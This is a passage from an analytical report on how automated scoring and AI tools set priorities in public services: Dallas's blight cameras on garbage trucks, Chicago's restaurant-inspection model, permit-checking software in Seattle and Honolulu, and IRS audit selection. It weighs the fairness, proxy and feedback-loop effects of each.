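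Dallas began testing the cameras in April 2026 and expanded their use over the summer. Most of what the public knows about the results comes from the local television station NBC 5, which obtained city records. Grace L. (2026), in *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns*, passes on the station's figures as they stood in September:

| Stage | Number | Share of flagged addresses |
|---|---|---|
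| Addresses the software flagged | more than 21,000 | 100% |
| Courtesy notices the city sent | about 3,700 | about 18% |
| Further enforcement cases it opened | about 300 | about 1.4% |
| Properties it cited (57 citations) | 34 | about 0.2% |

The shares are approximate because the city kept sending notices after NBC 5 counted the flagged addresses, but they show that staff were choosing a small part of what the software found. The number of notices was also growing quickly. The city had sent about 1,800 at the start of September and, by later that month, about 70% of its goal of around 5,200 a year.

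The city manager, Kimberly Bizor Tolbert, wrote that a courtesy notice "is not a warning or a violation", but one letter that NBC 5 reviewed included the words "violations identified", told the owner to correct them promptly, and warned that the city might otherwise issue a citation. Most people who got that letter would probably read it as a warning.

NBC 5 mapped detections by AI cameras on Dallas garbage trucks and found most of them in economically depressed parts of southern Dallas, according to Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House*. Residents told the station they feared for the Bottom, a historic neighborhood that began as a Freedmen's Town, a settlement of formerly enslaved people. Officials denied any intent to threaten it. On September 18, Corning (2026), in *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target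 low-income neighborhoods*, reported the station's finding that the citations fell disproportionately on homeowners who may not be able to afford repairs. The same day, Brown (2026), in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*, reported that residents and city leaders had concerns about privacy.

Council member Chad West proposed cutting the program's funding from the budget, then agreed to set the proposal aside when the city manager promised a hearing in December 2026. West thinks the cameras could help find illegal dumping sites but wants to know more about their effect on families. The city can end the contract with 10 days' notice and no penalty.

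### What staff review can and can't correct

Dallas's main answer to its critics is that a person reviews each case before the city acts. Christian and Gillespie promised "a human in the loop for all actions" and no automated ticketing. When the council in Huntsville, Alabama, considered truck cameras from the same company, the city administrator similarly promised "no enforcement bots", according to Axios's *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025).

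Staff review protects people from false alarms, because a reviewer can throw out a photo if the software mistakes a shadow for a hole in a wall. But reviewers work from the photos that the software flagged, usually starting with the highest scores, so they can't add a property that it passed over. Checking cases one at a time also doesn't reveal the overall pattern. All 3,700 notices could correctly cite grass that was too high, and most of them could still go to one part of the city.

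In City of Dallas' *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (2025), an assistant city manager also says that City Detect configures its software around needs the city defines, and trains it on varied neighborhoods, building styles, seasons and lighting to avoid biased results. Varied training examples should help, but the memo gives no error rates, either citywide or by neighborhood. More useful evidence would be the share of flags that staff reject in each part of Dallas, and what staff find when they check a random sample of photos the software didn't flag.

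Without those figures, the concentration in southern Dallas has at least two plausible explanations. The software may make more mistakes with older houses, or it may be accurate and visible disrepair may be more common where people have less money for repairs. The second seems likelier to explain most of the gap, and more accurate software wouldn't change that. In a rough parallel, ProPublica reported that Rochester, New York, ended its red-light camera program in 2016 partly because drivers from low-income neighborhoods received the most tickets. A city can ask whether it put its traffic cameras in the wrong places, but Dallas's trucks are supposed to pass every property, so the explanation has to lie in what the software looks for and how the city responds.

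### Whose violations a truck can photograph

A camera on a moving truck can photograph every condition on Dallas's list. The cameras can't zoom, and officials say they can't see over fences. A car rusting in a front yard is therefore easier to find than one behind a tall fence, and peeling paint is easier to find than bad wiring. Missing heat, mold, broken plumbing and blocked exits don't appear in the images. An apartment complex has one street front, however many households live there.

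This puts the burden mostly on people who own an older house close to the street and have little money to maintain it. It is easier on owners with fences or deep lots, and on landlords whose buildings look fine from outside. This can happen without anyone in Dallas intending it. "Blight" on the city's list means what a camera can photograph, so it is only a proxy for bad housing conditions and leaves out many of those most dangerous to the people inside. The score also doesn't consider whether the owner can afford the repair.

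Dallas also shows that getting into the queue isn't always a benefit. When New York overlooks a damaged tree in Queens, the people nearby lose a service, and an unprompted inspection would help them. But when Dallas finds peeling paint that no neighbor complained about, the owner gets a letter and possibly a fine, which also brings the city money. More complete detection makes tree care fairer, but it can make enforcement harsher for the people least able to comply. A city could use the same photos to provide help or to enforce its rules. It could respond to a picture of dumped tires by sending a crew to collect them or a notice to the owner of the lot, and it could offer repair money for a collapsing porch scored 4 before issuing a citation.

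Problems inside apartments are the hardest to find by either method. Tenants may hesitate to report a landlord who can decline to renew the lease, and repeat reports are a poor guide to problems that go unreported. The truck photographs only the outside wall. To find problems inside, a city has to send inspectors to buildings that nobody has complained about. It has far more buildings than inspectors, so it needs some way to guess which ones to visit.

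## What does a predicted-violation score measure?

Chicago has more than 15,000 places that sell or serve food and about three dozen people to inspect them. In 2015 its health department began using a statistical model to predict which places would have the worst violations. The city published the code and data, and outside researchers found that the score depends heavily on something other than the business being scored.

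### Sixteen inputs

The model estimates the probability that an inspector will cite at least one critical violation. Chicago's food code at the time listed 14 of these, which were immediate health hazards such as food kept at the wrong temperature, along with 15 serious and 16 minor violations. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019), the first independent analysis of the model, reports that the city built it from the records of 17,075 routine inspections between September 2011 and April 2014, about 14% of which led to a critical citation.

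The city used *logistic regression*, a standard method that gives each input a coefficient. For each restaurant, the program multiplies the inputs by their coefficients, adds the results to a constant to get a total, s, and turns s into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The effect of an input is easier to see in terms of odds, which are the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none. Adding b to s multiplies the odds by e^b. A license to serve alcohol has a coefficient of 0.411, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A restaurant with a 10% chance of a violation has odds of 1 to 9. With the license, the odds become 1.5 to 9, or about a 14% chance.

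Ten of the 16 inputs describe the restaurant, the weather and the neighborhood. They include violations at the last visit, the time since then, the age of the business license, alcohol and tobacco licenses, the day's high temperature, and nearby burglaries. A past critical violation and a past serious one each raise the odds, one by about 35% and the other by about 53%, but the two published lists of coefficients differ on which has the larger effect. Nearby sanitation complaints also count, so restaurants in neighborhoods where people readily report problems may score slightly higher.

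The other six inputs identify the inspector. To protect inspectors' privacy, the city sorted them into six groups by how often they cited critical violations and named the groups after its train lines. The table's last column shows the prediction for an invented restaurant whose other inputs alone would give it a 10% chance.

| Inspector group | Share of visits with a critical citation | Effect on the odds | Predicted chance for the same restaurant |
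|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 41% | × 4.7 | 34% |
| Blue | 26% | × 2.6 | 22% |
| Orange | 14% | × 1.2 | 12% |
| Green | 10% | × 0.78 | 8% |
| Yellow | 6% | × 0.50 | 5% |
| Brown | 2.5% | × 0.27 | 3% |

Suppose the brown-row restaurant also had a critical and a serious violation at its last visit and holds both licenses. Its predicted chance rises to 10%, still far below the 34% for a purple-row restaurant with a clean record and no licenses.

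Kannan and colleagues describe the group as the previous inspector's. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, take it to be that of the inspector making the visit the model is predicting. The city's list of predictors includes "Inspector assigned", which supports the second reading. Either way, the restaurant has no control over the inspector's group.

Chicago's director of food protection considered the scores along with other knowledge and practical limits, then assigned the visits. *Co-creating an Open Government Data Driven Public Service*, by McBride, Aavik and colleagues, draws on interviews with people involved in the project. It reports that before the model, staff assigned visits by risk and business considerations, in a way that still seemed somewhat random. It also reports that the first version of the model was wrong because its builders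 had misunderstood one of the variables.

### A test on visits that had already happened

The main evidence for the model comes from September and October 2014, when inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and cited 258 of them for at least one critical violation. Analysts later scored the same establishments and worked out what would have happened if inspectors had visited them from highest score to lowest, making the same number of visits each day.

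In their usual order, inspectors found 141 of the 258 places with violations, or 55%, in the first half of the period. In the model's order, they would have found 178, or 69%, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. A random order would be expected to find about half, and a perfect one would find all 258. The model's order would have reached places with violations 7.4 days earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 25 days, though it would have reached some later than the inspectors did.

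Nobody visited restaurants in the model's order during this test. The analysts only rearranged the dates, so the total was bound to be 258. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* made this clear and noted that the method found the same violations sooner, not more violations. Other accounts made the test sound like a field trial. Thompson's 2016 report for PBS, *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*, said that inspectors "found violations about seven days earlier than before". Tom Schenk, who led the project as Chicago's chief data officer, called the test a "citywide experiment" in *Food Inspections*, on a personal website, and said that inspectors found critical violations 25% faster afterward.

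Rearranging the dates is a reasonable first check, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that a restaurant with a violation on October 20 would also have had it on September 3, which would be false if, for example, its refrigerator failed in October. Kannan and colleagues found that temperature violations are more common in summer. They also compared branches of the same chain, using 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common chains, and again found more violations in warmer months.

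The other assumption is that the city can move any visit to any day. The model's order puts the purple group's visits near the front, and Singh and colleagues ask what the other inspectors would do meanwhile. If those inspectors took over some of the purple group's visits, they would probably cite fewer violations, and part of the seven-day gain would disappear.

Inspection records from after the launch don't show whether the model helped. Kannan and colleagues compared inspections before and after January 2015, when they say the department began using the model. They reasoned that if inspectors were catching problems sooner, they should find fewer violations when they responded to complaints. Instead, the rate of critical citations rose in both routine and complaint visits. But restaurants had opened and closed, inspectors may have become stricter after training, and city staff said that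 changes the state had asked for could explain the rise. Testing the model's effect would take a field trial in which some inspectors worked from its list and others from the usual one.

### Strict inspectors or bad restaurants

Purple-group inspectors may have cited more violations because they were stricter or because they visited worse restaurants. If the restaurants were worse, it was right to inspect them first.

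Singh and colleagues could separate the two explanations because inspectors from different groups had visited most of the establishments over the four years. They compared pairs of visits to the same establishment. When a brown-group inspector went first and a purple-group inspector second, often only the purple inspector found a critical violation, and it was much rarer for only the brown inspector to find one. Across the groups, inspectors from the group with the higher citation rate were more often the only ones to find a violation. Establishments visited by more than one group had about the same citation rates as the rest, so they don't seem to be unusual. The gap between 2.5% and 41% therefore comes mostly from the inspectors.

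The brown inspectors may have cited fewer violations because they preferred teaching, since an inspector can either write up a problem or help the owner fix it on the spot. The difference in citation rates therefore doesn't show that the purple inspectors were right or the brown ones careless. The Chicago Department of Public Health states in *Restaurant and Food Service Inspection Reports* that violations "are merely allegations" that owners can dispute at a hearing. The department also states that the posted results are not "intended to predict future findings", but the model used past citations to make such predictions.

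The score is best understood as the probability that a particular group of inspectors will write a critical citation at a particular restaurant. Including the inspectors is statistically sensible because it makes the prediction more accurate, but it becomes a mistake when the city uses the prediction to decide which kitchens are most dangerous.

### Whole districts move up or down

Inspectors in Chicago tend to work in certain areas. The purple group made all but 28 of its 1,277 visits in the city's central, north and far north areas. The brown group made about 80% of its visits on the west, northwest, southwest and far southwest sides. A score that puts strict inspectors' visits first therefore favors some neighborhoods.

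Singh and colleagues divided the data into 19 periods of 60 days, dropped three that didn't have inspections throughout, and repeated the city's test on the other 16, reordering the visits in each. In the order inspectors had followed, all nine parts of the city waited about equally long for inspectors to find a critical violation. In the model's order, four parts waited less than the citywide average and five waited longer, two of them by at least 10 days.

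The average waits for all inspections shifted in much the same way, whether or not the inspector found anything. Much of the gain in the favored areas therefore came from moving all their visits earlier, including those to clean kitchens. These delays are also simulated, so they show what would happen if the city followed the scores strictly. The director's adjustments may have reduced or increased the delays.

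Kannan and colleagues object on behalf of the restaurants, which can get a high score even if they passed their last inspection. Singh and colleagues are more concerned about customers who live near the restaurants that are inspected later. They treat an early inspection as a benefit to the neighborhood, though they admit this is a rough approximation, since people also eat far from home. They found only small differences by race and income, but couldn't tell whether the schedule was fair or their method was too crude to detect any unfairness.

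### Changing the scores or changing their use

Singh and colleagues deleted the inspector inputs and retrained the model. The differences between inspector groups shrank but remained, with no clear improvement for the regions. The other inputs still carry information about who inspects where. If strict inspectors work where there are more bars, for example, a model without the inspector inputs will attribute some of the effect of their strictness to alcohol licenses. Three retraining methods that add a fairness requirement did somewhat better but still left substantial gaps between regions.

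Singh and colleagues also tested two ways for the city to use the original model differently. In one, they left the model unchanged but set its inspector inputs to zero when scoring restaurants. Training had already separated the inspector's effect from the restaurant's, so the ranking could use only the restaurant's effect. This reduced the gaps about as much as the best retraining methods did.

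In the other, they ranked each group's visits separately. Suppose a strict inspector has two restaurants with scores of 40% and 25%, and a lenient inspector has two with scores of 6% and 2%. A single list puts both of the strict inspector's restaurants first. Separate lists put the 40% and 6% restaurants first, because each inspector starts with the highest score on their own list. With separate lists, the gaps between inspector groups became negligible, and the gap between the north and northwest sides also closed. Each group also keeps its usual number of visits a day, so every inspector still has work.

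Both changes found violations sooner than the inspectors' original order but later than the city's single list. When Singh and colleagues plotted speed against equality between regions, both changes were at or near the best available combinations, and the retrained models were well short of them. Some of the single list's speed advantage may not come from finding hazards sooner, because a kitchen that a brown-group inspector passed could easily be more dangerous than one that a purple-group inspector cited.

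### From citations to illness

Chicago inspects restaurants to keep people from getting sick, and citations are a proxy for that risk. The model makes the proxy coarser by treating all 14 critical violations alike. In the public records from 2010 to mid-2018, food temperature violations were the most common, appearing in about 9% of routine visits, while rodent and insect violations appeared in about 0.2%. A model that treats the two as equivalent will mostly learn to predict temperature problems.

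The evidence on whether inspection results predict illness is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite a study in the Seattle area that found more outbreaks at restaurants with worse scores, and one in Miami-Dade County that found no relationship. Results from one place may not apply elsewhere, because more than 3,000 state, local and tribal agencies inspect food businesses in the United States, often under different versions of the federal model code (Pilet, 2026, *Restaurant inspection data may help strengthen foodborne illness prevention*).

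The violations an inspector records also depend on the time of day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* summarizes a Harvard working paper by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel that analyzed thousands of food safety inspections. Inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in the day, so a restaurant visited fifth gets about 12% fewer than if it had been visited first. They also cite about 5% fewer when a visit might keep them past the end of their shift. Each extra violation at one restaurant raises the count at the next by 1.5%, apparently because a bad kitchen makes inspectors more critical.

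Ibanez and Toffel estimated that removing these effects would lead to 9.9% more citations and 19 million fewer cases of foodborne illness a year. The illness figure is hard to believe. Thompson cites a federal estimate of 48 million cases a year in the United States from all sources, including home cooking, so about 10% more citations would have to prevent about 40% of all cases. The finding about timing is much more credible because it depends only on citation counts.

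Evidence from customers instead of inspectors would help. Google and Harvard researchers built FINDER, a system that flags restaurants whose visitors later searched the web for symptoms of food poisoning. In Chicago, between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found violations at 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged, against 22.7% on routine visits. This percentage is the *hit rate*, the share of inspections that find the problem inspectors were looking for. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, compared with 9,495 routine visits in the same months. Kannan and colleagues point out that it can flag a restaurant only after somebody may already be ill. They add that a rising hit rate can mean either that inspectors are choosing well or that kitchens are getting worse.

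Online reviews are another possible source of data. Altenburger and Ho, in a 2019 re-analysis that Singh and colleagues cite, found that adding Yelp data didn't improve predictions of inspection scores. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) reports more encouraging results on a narrower task. It examined eight restaurants that Santa Clara County, California, had closed because of vermin. A score from past inspections flagged none of them in advance. When a language model also read the reviews posted since each restaurant's last inspection, the system flagged seven, on average 117 days before the closure.

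The two results are compatible because reviews may add little to predicting an ordinary score and still help when a customer sees a rat. But eight closures is a small sample, and the comparison group had only six or seven restaurants, two of which the final system also flagged. Reviews may also reflect prejudice. Kannan and colleagues cite research finding that people are more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. This is one reason Chicago trained its model only on routine inspections.

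### Inspections as training data

A city learns whether a kitchen has a violation only by inspecting it. If the score determines which kitchens inspectors visit, it also determines which inspection results are available to train the next model.

Suppose a strict inspector and a lenient one each cover 100 restaurants, and 20 in each group have a real hazard. The strict inspector cites 18 and the lenient one cites 4, so a model trained on the records predicts violation rates of 18% for the first group and 4% for the second. The next year, the city has staff for only 100 visits. It follows the scores and uses every visit on the first group, where the strict inspector again cites 18. The new records match the 18% prediction but include no visits that could correct the 4%. The city's hit rate rises from 11% to 18%, while the 20 restaurants with hazards in the second group go unvisited.

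Kannan and colleagues thought the risk of such a loop was fairly low in Chicago because the model only changed the order of visits, and every establishment would eventually get one. But the city wasn't reaching every establishment. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) found that the department was seriously understaffed and couldn't say when, if ever, it had last met the inspection standards. The audit also found that in 2015, the year the model launched, only 43.9% of high-risk establishments got the two inspections they were due, and only 24.8% of low-risk establishments had gotten their one inspection in two years. When a department is that far behind, a low place on the list can mean no visit at all.

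A feedback loop can form even where every restaurant gets a visit. Chicago's inspectors don't see the scores, but Kannan and colleagues suggest that an inspector who notices a restaurant early in the schedule may guess why and look harder. Rules about follow-up visits also affect the records. *Threshold Effects in Restaurant Inspections* (Healy, 2026) explains that in New York, an initial score of 13 points earns an A, while a score of 14 brings a second, unannounced inspection within a few weeks. That one-point difference determines whether the city collects more data on a restaurant, and a model that counts past violations will count more of them at restaurants the city visited twice.

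### The case for targeting

A schedule made without a model isn't neutral either. Chicago's inspectors differed just as much in strictness before 2015. When the city announced the model, it argued that an earlier visit helps everyone, because owners can correct a problem before it gets worse or makes someone ill. City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015) also says the department would use the scores to order visits among places already in the highest-risk category, so a neighborhood bar wouldn't displace a restaurant that handles raw chicken.

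Past results help predict violations. In Santa Clara County, Bhat and colleagues ranked restaurants by their last inspection score, giving it less weight as it aged. Visiting the top 30% would have caught 49% of the major violations, while a random 30% would be expected to catch about 30%. They also report that the ranking found violations 69 days sooner than inspecting in date order, but that comparison isn't like for like, because the date-order schedule visited every restaurant, not just 30% of them, and caught 89.7% of the violations.

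So a score of this kind is useful for deciding who goes first, but it is a poor reason to skip anyone. The case for targeting is strongest where a city will eventually visit everyone, and Chicago's staffing shortage weakened it there. Chicago did at least publish its model, whereas outsiders would have had little chance of noticing if a manager had quietly favored the strict inspectors' districts.

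### Whether Chicago still uses the model

It isn't clear whether Chicago still uses the model. Kannan and colleagues described it as current policy in 2019, but the city had replaced its food code in July 2018 and changed how it classifies violations, so the model was predicting a category from the old code. They recommended matching the old violation codes to the new ones so that the city could retrain the model.

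The public code last changed in April 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Chicago/food-inspections-evaluation*, a record of the project's files. In March 2019, Kannan's username posted a complaint that the data mixed restaurants with schools and hospitals, and the City of Chicago's *Chicago/food-inspections-evaluation* page still listed it as an open issue. The Chicago Department of Public Health's *Restaurant Inspection* describes how the department inspects about 16,000 establishments but doesn't mention a predictive model. The department may have retired the model, or it may be running a newer version that it hasn't published, in which case nobody outside the department can check whether the score still depends on the inspector.

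## How do deadlines, fees and fines change the order?

A restaurant in Chicago waits for an inspector, but a builder who needs a permit has to apply to the city and usually resubmit the application several times. A law or a published promise often sets a deadline for the city's answer, and the applicant pays a fee for it. The deadline and the fee both affect whose application the city handles first.

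### From application to permit

In Seattle, an application for a townhouse or other small home starts with intake screening, where staff check that every document is included and filled in. The typical application goes through that check 2.6 times. Then, in plan review, an average of six teams check the design against land use, fire and building rules. They send back corrections, the applicant revises the drawings, and the teams review them again. Each round takes about a month, and the typical application needs 3.7 rounds before approval. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, the median is 54.5 days for intake and 161 days for plan review, including the time applicants spend on revisions. The teams work at the same time, so each round lasts as long as its slowest team takes, and speeding up any other team doesn't shorten it.

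Automated plan checkers compare an applicant's uploaded drawings with a set of rules and list likely errors before staff see the file. In Seattle, Honolulu and Los Angeles, the software checks applications but doesn't rank them, although Honolulu has used the check to decide who goes first.

Seattle tested a tool called CivCheck between March and October 2025. Staff had already screened 29 applications for completeness and recorded 90 reasons for rejection. The software was set up to look for 55 of these and found 48, which gives the 87% accuracy that the city reports. The other 35 were outside its checks, so it found 53% of all the reasons staff had recorded. The City of Seattle (2026) concluded that the coverage of the checks matters as much to applicants as their accuracy.

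In plan review, the software and the reviewers agreed on 92% of 1,262 checks. In about 80 checks (6.4%), the software passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected. These misses do little harm while staff still review every plan, but they would matter a great deal if a city let the software's approval replace that review.

Seattle hasn't measured any time saved. Its figures are projections:

| Stage | Median days now | With the narrower set of checks | With the wider set of checks |
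|---|---|---|---|
| Intake screening | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |

The projections assume that applicants fix every error the software finds before they apply, and seem to leave out the days this would take. The wider set would have to eliminate a whole round of plan review, and the city isn't sure how much of its code software can check. The software also doesn't account for staff discretion. It flagged four applications for lacking a land survey that staff had waived, in one case because the work was inside an existing basement.

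Los Angeles has an optional tool, Archistar, for people rebuilding after the 2025 Palisades fire. In a slide presentation, Los Angeles County promises a cut from 12 months to less than one or two, but that is a sales claim. The tool can't yet check structural plans, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, according to another presentation (Los Angeles County, 2026).

Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting reports in *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* that reviews averaged 32.5 days for 19 home projects that used the CivCheck software and 73 days for 17 that didn't. Corrections averaged 7.7 and 23.5, respectively. The sample is small, and the applicants who used CivCheck had chosen to, so they may have been better prepared to begin with. Civil Beat, a Honolulu news site, also found that the city starts counting only after an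 application has left CivCheck, so some of the roughly 40-day difference may be time spent in CivCheck that nobody records.

### Honolulu's priority lane

In 2026, Honolulu began sending applications that had passed CivCheck into a "priority review queue". The city wanted to get people used to the software, so it rewarded applicants for how they had prepared their plans, regardless of danger or need. Commercial projects couldn't use CivCheck, so they couldn't enter the queue.

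Passing CivCheck could give a home only a temporary advantage over other homes. Since September 1, 2026, Honolulu has rejected applications for eligible home projects that haven't gone through CivCheck, as its Department of Planning and Permitting announced in *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026). Once every such home has passed the same check, passing it can't move one ahead of another.

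The requirement may still favor some applicants, because the department recommends having a design professional submit the plans. Applicants told Seattle they worried that a badly designed check would become another hurdle. Seattle's report also raises the possibility of charging people after their first several uses, which would probably cost inexperienced applicants the most.

### A deadline as an objective

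Many laws set a deadline for permit offices to answer. Texas, for example, gives a city 45 days to grant or deny a building permit or explain in writing why it hasn't. If the city explains, it has 30 more days to decide before it loses the fee.

An office that cares only about meeting deadlines will try to minimize the number of late answers. Suppose a reviewer has five applications due in ten days. Four need two days of work each and one needs five. If the reviewer starts with the long one, the applications are finished on days 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, so two are late. If the reviewer leaves the long one for last, only that one is late. Once the short ones are done on day 8, the long one can't meet its deadline, so finishing it wouldn't improve the office's record. The office then has an incentive to put every new two-day application ahead of it, for as long as new ones arrive. A penalty that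 grows with each late day would remove this incentive.

A deadline's effect also depends on what counts as an answer. If a letter asking for corrections counts, an office could reply within 30 days every time and still keep a typical Seattle application in plan review for five months. If the clock starts only when a file is complete, an office that is short of time has a reason to return files over small omissions. Seattle's intake checks include the north arrow on the site plan, and an applicant whose file comes back for a missing one has waited but isn't counted as late in the statistics.

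The deadline also doesn't measure the quality of the review. When Seattle examined its reviewers' corrections in a sample of applications, it found an error rate of 44% each for smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms. A reviewer who overlooks a missing alarm can still meet the deadline, and probably finishes sooner than one who catches it.

Honolulu's permit figures show that a single measure of time can leave out a lot. Civil Beat found that the median wait for a new building permit fell from 4 months to 2.5 after the city introduced new permit software, HNL Build, in August 2025. But only 30% of applicants got a permit within eight months, up from 20% the year before. The median therefore probably covers only issued permits, leaving out most applicants. The median wait for commercial building permits rose from 85 days to about four months, which the department attributes to the buildings'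 complexity and to unfilled jobs. The software also lets staff skip some stages of review, in a department where an examiner took bribes to move applications ahead.

A deadline for one department can't fix delays elsewhere. In July 2025, Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting (DPP) said total permit times were still "extensive" because of phases outside its own code review, according to Aloha State Daily's *DPP to launch new permitting software Aug. 4* (2025).

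### Who moves back when someone moves up

Applicants can sometimes pay for a faster review. Dallas has long offered an express service, the Q-Team, in which applicants pay extra to meet reviewers from several departments at once. Officials can also order faster reviews for certain projects. In December 2022, Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles told city departments to finish reviewing fully affordable housing projects within 60 days. After the 2025 fires, Bass ordered faster reviews for people rebuilding their homes, and her office presented the AI tool as a way to shorten the wait further.

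A paid fast lane moves back everyone else who needs the same reviewers, unless it brings in more staff. If a third of the applicants pay to go first, their wait falls from 0.9 weeks to 0.13 and everyone else's rises to 1.29, the same change as when the inspector in the earlier queue put hazards first.

If the fees pay for enough extra help to finish 11 jobs a week instead of 10, those who pay wait 0.10 weeks and the others wait 0.56, which is less than anyone waited before the paid lane existed. In this example, the people who don't pay wait less than before once the extra staff time exceeds about 4%. A paid lane is therefore easy to defend if its fees pay for additional reviewers, and much harder if the reviewers come from the ordinary line. The long-run risk is that a department that depends on those fees has less reason to shorten the ordinary line, because people pay more for speed when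 that line is slow.

An affordable housing lane usually can't pay for itself this way. The city has to find the money or make other applicants wait longer. The longer wait may well be the right choice, since someone waiting for a home they can afford arguably has a stronger claim than someone waiting for a deck. But a city that reports only how fast the new lane moves won't see how much longer the other applicants wait.

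### Choosing whom to audit

Money matters even more in enforcement, where the city decides whom to pursue. The best measurements come from audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns as well as those it suspects, so researchers can test a selection rule on cases that no rule chose. Chicago had no such random sample for its restaurants.

Suppose the agency can audit either of two returns. One has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error, and checking it by mail costs $25. The other has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error, and checking it in person costs $1,000.

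- An agency that ranks by likelihood of error picks the first return.
- An agency that ranks by expected dollars picks the second, since $8,000 is more than $900.
- An agency that ranks by dollars recovered per dollar spent goes back to the first, which returns $36 against $8. For the cost of one in-person audit it can do 40 by mail and expect $36,000.

The last rule is the c-mu rule with dollars in place of harm, so cheap cases rise to the top.

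Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested these rules on about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, with results scaled up to the whole country. They used the same type of machine-learning model each time and changed only what it predicted and how they ranked the results:

| Rank returns by | Yearly budget | Unpaid tax found | Audits that find no significant error | Who gets audited |
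|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an error over $200 | About 1.1 million audits | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | Low and middle earners, and none of the top 20% |
| Expected dollars | About 1.1 million audits | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | Mostly high earners |
| Expected dollars per dollar of cost | $125 million | $21.1 billion | 35% | Almost only low earners |

The first two rows are directly comparable because they cover the same number of audits. Ranking by likelihood has a much higher hit rate but finds less than a third of the money. A simpler model, closer to what the IRS has traditionally used, also ranked by likelihood and found $6.07 billion. The more accurate model found less because it was better at picking returns with easily predicted errors, and high earners' errors are larger but harder to predict. Black and colleagues also forced the likelihood model to treat income groups more equally.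 The strictest versions found less than $1 billion, whereas predicting dollars instead more than tripled the revenue and moved audits toward high earners.

The last row looks best on revenue because mail audits are cheap. In the highest income group, an audit can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. But the calculation counts only the examiner's time, and the IRS treats a taxpayer who doesn't reply to a letter as having made an error. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of a credit for low-income workers, in which up to 75% of the taxpayers lost because they didn't reply, the letter never arrived or the reply was inadequate. So people may not have owed part of the $21.1 billion.

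Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where audits pay. They studied in-person audits and included the cost of appeals and collection. According to NBER's summary, *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*, each dollar spent on audits brought in $6.29 from the top 0.1% of earners and $0.96 from the bottom half. People also paid more tax for years after an audit. With that included, the return was more than $12 for people between the 90th and 99th percentiles and $5 for the bottom half. The net return can therefore be higher for auditing the rich or the poor, depending on which audits and costs an agency counts.

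### Which errors count

The same choice affects race, even though the IRS doesn't collect it. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated race from names and addresses for about 148 million tax returns. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the credit for low-income workers. For these claimants, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other objectives while keeping the number of audits the same:

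| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The second row is close to the first, which suggests that the IRS was effectively looking for wrongly claimed credits. Many of those errors are about which children a taxpayer can claim. They are more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules fit some family structures badly. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide business income and so appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Software can therefore produce a threefold racial gap without using data on race, and changing its objective can reverse that gap.

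The new objective would make audits more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants, and the share of such cases would rise from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained auditors would have to do fewer audits.

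According to the GAO, the watchdog agency of the US Congress, the IRS had been judging its selection system for these credits mainly by the share of audits that led to no change. Elzayn and colleagues found in the 2023 version of their paper that minimizing that share tends to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers.

The IRS has since cut its audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims. The division that handles them started 86,521 in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. The division moved the staff to other audits and began testing new models, including one aimed at business expenses. But the IRS hadn't set a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and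 the poorest* that middle earners were still the least likely to face an audit.

### From tax audits to city fines

The finding most likely to carry over to cities is that the choice of target can matter more than the accuracy of the prediction. A city that ranks properties by the chance of finding a violation will favor violations that are easy to predict, while one that ranks them by return on staff time will favor violations that are quick to prove, such as the tall grass and peeling paint behind Dallas's notices. Staff can check a photo of an overgrown yard in far less time than they can inspect the wiring in an apartment building.

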